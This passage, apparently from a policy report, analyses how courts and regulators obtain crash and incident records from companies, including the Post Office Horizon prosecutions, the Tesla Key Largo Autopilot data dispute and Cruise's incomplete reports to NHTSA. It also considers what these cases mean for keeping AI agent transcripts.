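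The deletions from the sample are more serious. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI deleted more than a million of the chosen conversations before handing them over, and replaced them with others. This would be harmless if the deleted conversations resembled the rest, but Stein had already accepted that they might not. If one in 20,000 of the 19 million surviving conversations contained copied text, but one in 2,000 of a million deleted ones did, the original sample would have contained 950 + 500 = 1,450 such conversations. Replacing the deleted million with conversations like the surviving ones would reduce the total to 1,000, so the sample would understate the copying by almost a third. Nobody can now check the real figure, because the deleted conversations are gone.

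Investigating a single AI incident usually requires only one run and the runs that led up to it, so the loss of privacy would be far smaller. The delay is the more worrying precedent, because an agent's transcript may survive for only 30 days.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to Computer Weekly, this presumption replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required proof that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. Once someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, according to the Expert Witness Institute, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it did not.

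The Post Office's Horizon system shows how badly this can go wrong. Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, which kept branch accounts from 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those prosecutions, so it was both the alleged victim and prosecutor.

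Fujitsu held the audit data, a detailed record of each branch's transactions. The Post Office's contract gave it a yearly allowance of extracts from this data, with a charge for more, but it often prosecuted without them. Subpostmasters could see only recent transactions on their own branch's terminal, and they lost that access when they were suspended. Defendants also lacked Fujitsu's internal records of known faults. To rebut the presumption, they had to identify a possible fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults.

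Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon. A few days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a report on a bug that had caused discrepancies at about 60 branches, but her defence never saw it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

The audit data also had weaknesses. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could insert or change branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2013 a Post Office analyst, Helen Rose, examined a cancelled bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The standard audit data appeared to show that the subpostmaster had cancelled it, but Horizon had done so automatically after losing its connection. A defendant who obtained the standard data might therefore have found it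 incriminating.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown on screen as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

The presumption made it easier for the Post Office to prosecute without looking at the audit data, because nobody had to prove that Horizon was sound until the defence had found a fault. Defenders of the presumption can reply that the Post Office already had a legal duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and broke it. Section 69 might not have prevented this either, since Fujitsu would have supplied the evidence that Horizon worked, and its employees did testify in Horizon's favour. That is good reason to doubt that bringing back the certificate requirement would be enough.

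The Starmer government opened a consultation in January 2025 with the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The ministry warned in its press release that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down cases. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform, citing reports that the courts' own service had covered up a software bug that made evidence disappear. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the government left office in 2026. In September 2026 the official website still listed the consultation only as closed, and the presumption apparently remained in place.

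The ministry wanted any reform not to apply to evidence that a device merely captures or records. This exclusion would be a mistake for AI agents, because courts would go on presuming that an agent's transcript was sound even when the recording software was at fault, as it was with SWE-agent's missing tool calls.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, under national laws that each member state has to pass.

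Suppose a family's AI agent deletes their only copies of ten years of photographs. The family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, such as its messages to the agent and the empty folder. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. This can include documents that the developer compiles for the disclosure. These may be easier to read than the raw data, but they bring back the problem of selective summaries, so the family should ask for the raw data as well.

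If the developer fails to disclose the transcript, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The same presumption applies if the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

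The duty covers only evidence at the developer's disposal. If the transcript was routinely deleted before the family complained, the developer may have nothing to disclose and so may not have breached the duty. Another provision could still help the family. The court must presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The family would not have to explain how the AI system works. National courts will have to decide how far this provision covers a missing log.

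The retailer could not use these provisions, because only individuals can claim under the directive and it does not cover damage to data used for professional purposes. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let companies as well as individuals seek evidence about high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Exclude the evidence, infer the worst or shift the burden

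When part of a record is missing, a court can refuse to consider what remains. This protects people from a misleading fragment, but it can also exclude good evidence because of an irrelevant fault. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), an English court threw out a breath test under section 69 because the machine's clock was more than an hour slow, although the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading. The House of Lords reversed the decision. Exclusion can also help the party that lost the record. If the retailer needs the surviving half of the transcript to prove its case, excluding that half helps the developer. News Plaintiffs therefore ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample but still let the publishers use it to show how ChatGPT works.

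Alternatively, the court can presume that the missing record would have hurt the developer's case. How reasonable this is depends on how often innocent developers lose records. Suppose that, before anyone considers the missing log, the agent is as likely as not to have been at fault. Suppose also that developers at fault destroy half of the logs that would otherwise survive, and that innocent developers destroy none.

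| | Routine deletion removes 90% of logs | Accidents destroy 2% of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the log is missing if the agent was at fault | 95% | 51% |
| Chance that it is missing if the agent was not at fault | 90% | 2% |
| Chance that the agent was at fault, given a missing log | 51% | 96% |

A missing log is strong evidence of fault when developers must keep their logs and rarely lose them, but it is almost no evidence when logs are routinely deleted. Automatically inferring fault from a missing log would therefore be unfair to a developer that deletes on a lawful schedule. The American rule avoids this by requiring intent, but it leaves the injured party with little recourse when a company has merely been careless.

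Shifting the burden of proof settles who loses if the evidence remains inconclusive, a question Zhao left open, and it does not require the court to guess what the record contained. But if a storage fault destroyed the log that would have cleared a developer, the developer may have to pay for harm it did not cause. Developers would also have reason to keep every conversation for years, which would be worse for users who never sued anyone. The burden can also fall on the wrong person, as it did with the subpostmasters.

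For civil claims, the objection is weakest where the law already specifies which records the developer must keep and for how long. The developer can then avoid most losses by following the rule, and it is better placed than its customers to insure against the rest. Without such a rule, a court has to decide after the harm whether the developer should have kept a log it never promised to keep.

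## The Key Largo crash: Tesla's missing record in court

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla had kept the crash log but told a federal court that it didn't have it. The crash happened on the night of 25 April 2019, when George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver assistance system. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee was on a call to an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. He had pushed the car to 62 miles per hour, 17 over the limit. It ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

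Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. They settled separately with McGee. Their case against Tesla was that Autopilot should not have worked on a road it was not designed for, and that the system did too little to keep drivers watching the road. They needed to know what the car had detected before the impact and how it had responded.

### The upload

Judge Beth Bloom heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla handles crash data. After a crash, the car's computer packs its data into a single file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla's system unpacks the snapshot and spreads its contents across several servers. Staff can look up the data by the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. They can also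 turn it into an "augmented video" that shows what the car's software was detecting, processing and commanding, information that an ordinary event data recorder doesn't store.

McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla as designed. The fullest press account, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* by the Washington Post's Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the crash happened at 9:14 p.m. in Florida, that Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and that the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. Teslas do this routinely after an upload. The data stayed on the chip, but the car could overwrite them. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which is hostile to Tesla but quotes the trial transcript at length, reports that the file arrived at 6:16 p.m. California time, two minutes after the crash.

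### The police investigation

Corporal David Riso led the Florida Highway Patrol's investigation. According to testimony quoted by Electrek, Riso asked a Tesla lawyer in May 2019 whether he needed a subpoena for the crash data. The lawyer said a letter would do and told Riso what to write in it. Tesla then supplied call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, along with the owner's manual, but not the Autopilot data. The plaintiffs later alleged that Tesla had steered Riso away from the snapshot. A company lawyer might also dictate such a letter routinely, and comparing it with letters from other investigations would help show whether this one was routine.

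In June, Riso took the car's central touchscreen computer and its Autopilot control unit, which held what remained of the snapshot, to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the meeting. A technician plugged the touchscreen computer into another Tesla, copied some data to Riso's thumb drive and told him that the data were corrupted.

The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the unit had been transmitting data during the visit. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the unit starts automatic processes, such as software updates, any of which could have overwritten the snapshot. Riso watched the technician throughout and kept custody of both computers, so the chain of custody was intact even while the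 evidence was at risk.

### Tesla's search, and the copy in police storage

The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023, during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Tesla says its search found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot under either identifier. It concluded that the car had never sent one.

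At a hearing in March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any augmented video that existed. The two sides couldn't agree on the wording of a written order and returned to court in May, when Tesla said it had no log data beyond what it had already produced. It also said it had no access to the car's computers, which it understood the Highway Patrol still had.

The Highway Patrol did have them, and the plaintiffs obtained them that August. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to find out what it held. One of the plaintiffs' advisers objected strongly. He was a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart and copying their contents. He thought this was just what someone would suggest to destroy the evidence. Switching on a computer is also the ordinary way to find out what is on it, so the proposal reveals little about Tesla's motives.

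The two sides agreed on terms for the hacker to access the data, and they inspected both computers together on 30 October 2024. Tesla recovered more log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' lawyers took a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents to a Starbucks near Miami airport, where the hacker opened it on a laptop. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with the car's record that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

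### What the snapshot showed

The hacker used the data to make an augmented video, which the plaintiffs played to the jury. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, the car would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The video also shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs said that separate radar data, which Tesla had also handed over late, showed the Tahoe at more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away.

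Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Electrek reports that the recovered data contained no alert telling McGee to take over, although Moore found that the car could issue one. The data also showed that the car's map marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, yet Autopilot stayed on.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the file "an amazingly helpful piece of information" for the defence because it showed an attentive driver would have had time to react. Two seconds is not long, but McGee could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road before the car detected the Tahoe. Tesla also stressed that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

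Both sides could use the file because they were answering different questions. The file was good evidence of what the car detected and did, but it couldn't settle how much a manufacturer should do to protect other people from a careless driver.

### The judge's ruling before the trial

The plaintiffs asked Bloom to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it without a trial, or at least by treating Autopilot as defective. They alleged that someone at Tesla had deliberately tried to delete the snapshot from its servers, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. Tesla answered that it had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, been negligent.

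In April 2025 Bloom ruled that Tesla's failure had been negligent, but she was "not persuaded" that the company had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. The plaintiffs had the data by then, three months before the trial, so the delay had not damaged their case. She ordered Tesla to pay their legal and expert costs for obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video.

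Bloom found too little evidence to prove a cover-up under a standard that she called "exceptionally high", but people on both sides have overstated her ruling. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) told her that she had found no cover-up. Electrek wrote that Tesla was "undeniably" covering up, which goes further than any court has in this case.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed 33%, or about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

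Only the jurors know how much the missing file affected their verdict. Bloom ruled during the trial that Tesla's handling of the data could not support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about Autopilot's defects. Tesla objected that its conduct after a crash can't show whether the car was defective before it, and that the plaintiffs had said the evidence was relevant only to punitive damages. Tesla also quoted Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

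Tesla has a point. Losing a file is evidence of a defect only if the company lost it because it knew what the file contained, and Bloom had already found the evidence of intent insufficient. The jurors had also seen the recovered video, which gave them direct evidence of how Autopilot behaved.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it owes, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's lowest alternative figures would have cut the total to about $46 million, less than the $60 million it could have settled for before the trial. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused Tesla's requests, writing that the evidence "more than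 supported" the verdict.

Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, business groups and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia did the same, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December. If Tesla wins a new trial over the data evidence, the next jury might watch the video without learning how the plaintiffs got it.

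### Concealment, carelessness or routine deletion

A company that says it has no record might be hiding the record, might have searched badly, or might have deleted it on schedule, and we would expect different evidence in each case.

| Evidence to check | Concealment | Careless search | Routine deletion | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's copy | Gone, or removed from the index | Still there | Gone | Still there, but Tesla says neither identifier led to it |
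| Any deletion | By a person with a reason to hide the file | None, or an unrelated mistake | By a program, on schedule | Probably by a person, on an unknown date |
| Files from similar crashes | Still there | Mostly still there | Gone at the same age | Tesla produced some in other lawsuits |
| Use of the file before the denial | Likely | Unknown to those searching | Possible | Disputed |

Routine deletion explains why the car discarded its own copy, but not why Tesla failed to produce a file that was still on its servers. Tesla either concealed that file or was careless in looking for it.

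The strongest evidence for concealment came from a software engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team who, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement that it had the data all along. Somebody may have removed one copy, or its index entry, while the contents survived elsewhere on the servers, which would also explain why both searches failed.

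The date of that deletion matters, but Thadani and Siddiqui place it only within the five and a half years between the crash and the hacker's discovery. A deletion the day after the plaintiffs requested the file would be damning, while one made in 2020, before anyone sued, by an engineer clearing hundreds of old files would look like a mistake. A log of changes to the index, with times and user names, could distinguish the two.

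Records of who opened the file would also help. Schreiber claimed at the trial that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If the people who told the court that the snapshot did not exist had already seen that analysis, a careless search would not plausibly explain their statement. But if a different team had opened the file in 2019 and the people searching in 2023 didn't know about it, the cause could have been disorganisation rather than dishonesty.

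Smith's assurance to the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" such helpful data carries little weight, because Tesla could judge the file helpful only after reading it, and Tesla says it did not know it had the file. That Tesla found the file soon after the plaintiffs showed the car had sent it also means little, because a company caught hiding a file would do the same.

On the public evidence, carelessness explains most of what happened, but it explains the probable deletion least well. Smith said Tesla had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper, and called the affair a "perfect storm". Adam Boumel, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said too much was going on "for it to be anything other than intentional".

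A different Florida court did find deliberate misconduct by Tesla, in another wrongful death case. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the October 2025 order, in which Judge Michael Robinson found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two orders from 2023. In March 2025 Tesla had produced about 5,200 pages that included none of the requested testing records. On 25 July, four days before the hearing, it handed over 123,000 pages that did include them. Robinson could compare Tesla's conduct with two specific orders, whereas Bloom was dealing partly with a spoken instruction whose meaning the parties disputed. Electrek's article on the appeal wrongly places Robinson's finding in the *Benavides* case. The finding may make Tesla's explanations in general less credible, but it is not evidence of what happened to the Key Largo file.

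### Why the plaintiffs could recover the file

The plaintiffs were lucky above all that the Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers for five years, because Tesla could change data on its own servers but not on a chip in a police evidence room. The car's copy survived only because nothing had overwritten it, including when the unit was running at the service centre.

The car had also recorded that Tesla received the upload. Without that record, the plaintiffs would have had the data but no proof that Tesla had it too. Electrek reports that Moore also recovered the snapshot's name, its exact location on Tesla's servers and its hash. The hash worked like an outside checkpoint, because anyone could use it to test whether the file Tesla eventually produced was the one the car had sent. Tesla's own software wrote the record before anyone knew there would be a dispute, and nobody had planned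 for it to be used this way.

Discovery gave the plaintiffs the right to demand the file, question Tesla's staff under oath and take part in the inspection. These rights alone did not produce the snapshot, because a company can respond that it has no file, whether it believes this or is pretending. The plaintiffs also had to be willing to go to trial. *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (Tollefson, 2025) quotes another of their lawyers, Todd Poses, as saying that the families "turned down a fortune" so that a jury could hear the facts. The offer was confidential, so accepting it might have kept much of this history private.

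Finally, someone had to be able to read the data. Tesla's engineers had worked on the same unit without recovering the snapshot, and Tesla called the method that did recover it "unconventional and untested".

The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls on crash data, and that he could not extract the file if the same crash happened today. If he is right, police could hold a car's computer for years and still need Tesla to read its data.

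## What crash investigators and road regulators can demand from manufacturers

The Key Largo plaintiffs got Tesla's crash data more than five years after the crash, and only because they sued. Public authorities can ask for data much sooner, but what they learn depends on which of four powers they have.

A company with a duty to report writes its own account of a crash and files it by a deadline. Officials with the power to demand documents choose the questions, and the company searches its own files for the answers. Officials with the power to seize or copy raw data can take the car, its computer or a copy of the contents. A continuous feed sends selected data to the authority before anyone knows which trip will end in a crash.

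| Power | A falsehood it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | An account that conflicts with the police record, a news story or the company's earlier report | A crash that the company leaves out and nobody else notices |
| Demand for documents | "We didn't know that at the time" | A file that the company says it doesn't have |
| Seizure or copying | A wrong description of what the car did | Events the car never recorded, or data that only the manufacturer can decode |
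| Continuous feed | A record that someone rewrote after the crash | Anything outside the chosen data |

A report proves little on its own, but it commits the company to a dated account of events, and the authority can punish the company if that account turns out to be false.

### A complete video and an incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California DMV, which licenses driverless cars in the state, adds that the car reached 7 miles per hour while trying to pull over. Cruise later said the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact,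 so it looked for a place to park when it should have made an emergency stop.

The car's cameras recorded the whole incident. This timeline comes from detailed notes that Luu, a software engineer, published on the later investigation by Cruise's outside lawyers. Within minutes the car sent Cruise a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't alert anyone for another four hours. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineering director, told colleagues in a company chat that the car had driven on by one or two car lengths. By the time Cruise began briefing officials that morning, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging, including some of those giving the briefings.

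Cruise gave several authorities a misleading account of the crash, even though nobody had edited or deleted the video and it would have passed every integrity test in this field.

### What each authority saw and heard

Cruise spoke to the following authorities on 3 October. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry paying passengers.

| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
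|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call and a written report, neither of which mentioned the dragging | 3 October, before the written report |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | A meeting; the two sides dispute how much of the video played | 13 October, by the DMV's account |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the second movement | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | A meeting where the full video played several times | 3 October |

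Cruise's employees tried to show NHTSA the video during their call, but technical problems kept the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They described the crash aloud but left out the dragging. They sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, by Luu's timeline, Cruise filed its written report. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's narrative ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. The follow-up report of 11 October ended at the same point. The paralegal who filed it had checked for updates, but nobody had said to add the dragging.

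The DMV meeting is harder to reconstruct. The California DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had played the complete video "multiple times", but the Highway Patrol, whose officers also attended, backed the DMV. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, and that internet trouble probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no officials. Both accounts could be sincere, because officials could have mistaken a frozen video for one that had ended.

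The CPUC heard about the crash by telephone. The official who took the call recalled, in a sworn statement filed by the commission (CPUC, 2023), being told that the car had "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance". The official also swore that the caller had not offered any video, but Cruise's employees told their lawyers that the commission had declined one. Dilgassa (2023), an analyst at the commission, stated under penalty of perjury that the commission received the video on 19 October, in response to a formal data request.

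The city officials had a working connection. They saw the car drag the woman and asked about it.

Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's explanation that its staff had meant to let the "video speak for itself" and then answer questions. The city meeting supports this. So does the upload to NHTSA, since a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to send the footage to its federal regulator. But a bad internet connection cannot explain why the written report left out the dragging, because whoever drafted it had plenty of time to describe what the car did after it stopped.

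### How the omission came out, and what it cost

The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. On 6 October *Forbes* also reported the dragging, citing a local politician. Cruise had given different authorities different amounts of information, and they discovered the gaps when they talked to each other. Outside parties that hold a log's checkpoints can likewise detect a forked log by comparing them.

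On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It said that the car had behaved dangerously and that Cruise had failed to disclose how. Cruise first described the dragging in a federal crash report on 3 November.

Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle. In January 2024, a judge refused to send the case to mediation (CPUC, 2024). Cruise paid the maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million fine and accept at least two years of extra reporting. By then it had reviewed its other crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

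In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. The admission seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. But the firm mostly judged the meetings, while the charge concerned the written report, and companies sometimes settle charges they might have beaten at trial.

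The three payments total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits mattered far more to Cruise, which needed cars on the road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

NHTSA's case was easy to prove because it had the raw video and a written answer to a specific question. The video showed the dragging and gave NHTSA reason to doubt the company's narrative, while the written report gave it a false statement to punish. An incident form for AI agents could borrow the question by asking what the agent did after the harmful action, since an agent that deletes a database and then tries to restore it may do more damage in the attempt.

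### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise filed its reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

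A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, and any of the following happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car;
- an airbag deployed;
- a tow truck removed a vehicle, if the car had an automated driving system.

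Manufacturers report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly, usually when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a manufacturer can't leave one out because the software handed control back just before it happened.

The earlier version, which applied to Cruise, gave companies one day to report and required an update on the tenth day. The five-day deadline gives them more time to get the facts right, but also to agree on how to present them. Companies must still file an update in the month after they receive materially new information on items such as the narrative.

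Under the order, a manufacturer counts as knowing about a crash even if its only source is an unverified news story, customer complaint or lawsuit. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose own telemetry failed could say it never knew.

The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise left its two reports uncorrected for 31 and 23 days. At today's maximum daily rate, the penalty for those 54 days would be $1,505,196, almost exactly what Cruise paid, although the consent order contains no explanation of how the two sides chose the amount.

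NHTSA's crash reporting order will run until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes the agency's plan to replace it with a permanent rule.

Reports mainly help NHTSA find crashes that deserve a closer look. A batch of them led it to investigate whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable driver assistance system than Autopilot, could recognise when glare or fog had degraded its view. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA has stronger powers under federal law once it is investigating. It can demand records and sworn answers, inspect and copy a manufacturer's records, and impound a crashed vehicle for up to 72 hours, which is long enough to copy the car's computer if somebody knows how to read it.

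### Tesla's late reports

A reporting duty fails if the company doesn't notice its own crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into more than 120 Tesla reports, many of them submitted "several months or more" after the crash (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

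NHTSA could spot the delay by comparing the crash dates with the report dates, both supplied by Tesla. But it could not tell from the reports when Tesla first knew of each crash, and the legal deadline depends on that. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) therefore required Tesla to provide the date it first received notice of each crash, along with the documents supporting each answer. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and an explanation of entries that gave the source only as "Internal Data Process Review".

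Two of NHTSA's other questions are about crashes that might be missing from Tesla's reports. NHTSA asked what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges a crash that Tesla's own data do not confirm. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a particular crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had learned about from a newspaper. NHTSA could not have found that crash by checking the reports Tesla submitted, so it needed a source that Tesla did not write.

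Tesla may well be telling the truth about the fault. A log of the outages' times and causes would support its explanation if someone recorded it during the outages rather than in response to the letter.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes. It cannot fine a company or order a recall, and it investigates few road crashes. But it has more control over evidence than NHTSA usually exercises. It can issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. Its investigators can enter a crash site, take the wreckage and inspect any related records. The law also gives the board sole authority to decide how to test the evidence, who tests it and who may watch. In the Key Largo case, a Tesla technician plugged a crucial computer into another car while a police officer looked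 on. In an NTSB investigation, the board would have decided how to examine the computer before anyone plugged it in.

Investigators who have a car's data may still be unable to read it. After a fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, no tool on the market could read the relevant data from the Tesla, so the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to convert the data into usable measurements with the company's own software. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that cars with automated systems record standard data that NTSB and NHTSA investigators could readily obtain.

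The NTSB gets the expertise it needs by making companies parties to the investigation. A party supplies engineers, sees the factual evidence as it comes in and may propose findings. In return it accepts the board's direction and agrees not to release investigative information without permission. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party, and parties take no part in writing the board's analysis. The arrangement gives the manufacturer an early look at evidence that victims' families may not see for months. It also has the people who understand the system work directly with investigators, who can check what they say.

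Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation after a Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, killing the driver, Walter Huang. A week later, Tesla said publicly that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the last six seconds and that he had received several warnings earlier in the drive. The NTSB objected to the release and removed Tesla as a party in April. Tesla said it had withdrawn because the NTSB wanted it to keep quiet for more than a year.

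In June the NTSB's preliminary report confirmed that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, but it also included facts Tesla had left out. The car had detected his hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds, and the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last three seconds the car had sped up from 62 to 70.8 miles per hour, with no braking or evasive steering. Every fact in Tesla's statement was accurate, but a reader would have thought Huang had ignored a string of recent warnings.

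The board's final report in 2020, based on the full evidence, found that the car had steered out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. After the board removed Tesla as a party, the company could no longer take part in the investigation, but it could still be subpoenaed. It seems right that a party that breaks the rules should lose its privileges but still have to meet its obligations.

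People suing for damages can make only limited use of the NTSB's work, because federal law bars them from using any part of the board's report as evidence. In its regulations, the NTSB interprets this as covering the report that contains the board's conclusions, and allows courts to admit its investigators' separate factual reports. Investigators may testify about what they observed, normally in a deposition rather than at trial, but may not give opinions about the cause. A plaintiff can therefore use the 34-second figure but not the board's view of why Huang died. As with the limits in Annex 13, the restriction probably makes companies more willing to help, but a family may have to pay its own experts to reach a conclusion the government has already published.

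### Britain, California and continuous feeds

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines all four powers. Each self-driving car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. The government can require the company to collect and share specified data as a condition of approval. Officials can demand further information and, with a warrant, search the company's premises. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame and can seize evidence.

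The Act also makes it a crime for such a company to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is false or misleading, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. A British prosecutor could charge an omission like Cruise's directly, whereas American prosecutors had to treat it as the falsification of a record. These provisions are untested, because as of 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

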